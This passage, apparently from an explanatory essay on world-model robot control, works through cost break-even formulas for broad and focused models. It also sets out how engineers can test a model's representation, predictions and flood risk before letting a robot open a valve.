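The sum should also include the harm a robot does before engineers refit its model. In the earlier valve example, a robot that couldn't tell a full tank from an empty one earned 5 points less per opportunity. If it has 30 opportunities before the refit, it loses 150 points. If 25 points equal one unit of cost, this loss adds 6 units to the focused model's cost for that expansion.

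Let $h_B$ and $h_F$ be the harm per expansion under each model, $d$ the broad model's extra running cost per year and $u$ the number of expansions per year. The break-even point becomes

$$n = \frac{B - F}{(f + h_F) - (b + h_B) - d/u}.$$

If the broad model requires more resources at the start and the denominator is zero or negative, the broad model never catches up. The next table shows the illustrative example with one change at a time.

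| Change to the example | Expansions needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Engineers start from an existing video model, so $B = 18$ | 0.9 |
| The broad model costs 3 more per year to run, with one expansion a year | 15 |
| The broad model costs 9 more per year to run, with one expansion a year | Never |
| Harm is 6 per expansion with the focused model and 1 with the broad one | 6.4 |
| Harm is 1 per expansion with the focused model and 6 with the broad one | 22.5 |
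| The broad model saves nothing on half of the expansions | 20 |

The broad model could cause more harm if a convincing video of a dry floor led the engineers to enable the valve too soon. The last row matters because an unprecedented action may need as many trials with a broad model as with a focused one.

### What to check before enabling the valve

Before letting the robot use the valve, engineers can check whether the model's frozen representation contains the water level, which the action depends on, by training a small classifier to read it from the model's hidden states. They should measure the classifier's accuracy separately for full and empty tanks, so that one that always outputs "empty" doesn't pass. They should also test it on predicted future states, where plain MuZero lost track of a game character. If the classifier fails, the engineers will have to retrain the representation.

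The next check compares the model's predictions with the results of a few safe trials, for example with the supply pipe closed or the valve open only slightly. How much error is acceptable depends on how well the other actions score. If the model predicts 10 points for opening the valve and the best other action earns 3, an overestimate of less than 7 doesn't change which action is better. The engineers should run these trials at random times, because a careful operator would otherwise choose the safest ones.

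A run of trials without a flood may prove less than it seems to. After $n$ independent trials with no flood, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a flood is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

With the rewards used earlier, a robot that can't see the gauge should open the valve only if the chance of a flood is below 1/11, or about 9%. Twenty trials without a flood put an upper limit of 14% on that chance, so the engineers would need 32 to bring the limit below 1/11. The limit applies only to conditions like those in the trials, so 32 trials with an empty tank would provide no evidence about a full one.

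Finally, the engineers can calculate the values of the old actions with and without the valve command available. A large change, like the earlier rise in the value of waiting beside a full tank, shows which old predictions now matter. They can check those predictions against existing records and refit any that are wrong before anyone opens the valve.

A world action model such as DreamZero is harder to check. Engineers can train a classifier on its internal representation, but they can't choose a command and get a predicted outcome, and the model produces no values to compare. They would need a separate model that accepts commands, or supervised trials of the policy. With either kind of system, they can start by enabling the valve only in conditions that the trials covered, such as when the gauge is visible and shows an empty tank.
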